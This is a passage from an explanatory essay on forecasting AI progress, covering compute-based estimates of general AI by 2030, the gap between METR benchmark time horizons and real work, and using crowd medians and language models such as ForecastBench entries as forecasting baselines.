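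For tasks that AI can't do, Erdil would reason from the human brain. He thinks developers already have enough computing power, and on most tasks enough data, to match a brain, but lack a good enough learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take between the computation people have already used, at most about 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper limit for evolution, with each factor of ten in between equally likely. He expects total computation to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 factors. That gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then, which he halves to 10% to allow for errors in the argument.

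Laplace's rule, applied at the end of 2024 to the years since 1956, gives general AI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Erdil thought the true figure was significantly higher than 10%, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. But the part of his argument he quantified gives almost the same answer as Laplace's rule.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. His objection therefore applies mainly to forecasts many years ahead and to tasks on which AI scores close to zero. Straight-line extrapolation does badly in those cases, but a base rate may not. The two-year saturation rule, for example, came within about 3 points of November's score on the Remote Labor Index.

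Nobody can fix the problem completely, because people can't write questions about abilities they haven't thought of. Neither forecasts nor baselines are tested on what the question writers leave out, so a good record on today's benchmarks is only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about AI in 2036.

### What a benchmark line leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark may be a poor guide to how well AI does real work. Naam makes this argument against time horizons, citing the 33-fold gap between horizons projected from benchmarks and OpenAI's own figure for its research work. If Naam is right, a forecaster could beat every baseline on METR's chart and still be very wrong about what AI can do in an office.

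METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. The people who set its human times know no more about a task than a new hire would, so someone familiar with the project would probably finish sooner. In METR's research, AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

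If real work lagged behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, the trend would still be useful. That factor is about five doublings, so real work would reach each level 20 months later if horizons double every four months, or 35 months later if they double every seven. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark projections did. Epoch AI gives a reason to take this seriously, since the acceleration it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to work that is harder to check.

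Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether the gap will keep growing. Either way, the objection is to how people interpret the benchmark, so METR's trend is still the right baseline for forecasting METR's next result.

### Crowds and language models

Some forecasts are easy to obtain but aren't naive. The most familiar example is the median of a crowd's forecasts. Anyone can look up the current forecast on Metaculus or Manifold, but it reflects the knowledge and reasoning of everyone who took part.

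If a forecast beats the trend but only matches the crowd, it contains real information about the future, but a reader who has already seen the crowd's median learns nothing more from it. For a fair comparison, the crowd's forecast has to be made on the same day as the forecast being tested, since a crowd that answers a month later has seen another month of news. If the crowd is small, its forecast should also leave out the forecaster's own answer.

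A language model can now supply a similar reference for any question, even one no crowd has considered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from July 2026. ForecastBench continually tests AI forecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as economic series, share prices and records of armed conflict.

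The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. On the questions from prediction platforms, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. In an early ranking based only on the generated questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

Two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally accurate. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, that chance was 14–16%. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison also relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

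Cassi AI's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. An ordinary chatbot given one prompt and no search results may do considerably worse, and skill at forecasting share prices may not carry over to AI benchmarks.

To use a language model as a baseline, a forecaster should record the exact model, prompt, tools and date, and save the answers. Companies withdraw models, so the forecaster may not be able to ask again later. Taking the median of several answers reduces randomness.

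Language models are poor baselines for backtests. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may include the best SWE-bench Verified score from 2025, and telling the model to ignore it doesn't solve the problem. Language models' accuracy also changes with each release, so a forecaster's skill score against the latest model can fall from 0.2 to 0 even if the forecaster hasn't gotten worse. The no-change forecast and a fixed trend rule avoid this second problem because they stay the same from year to year.
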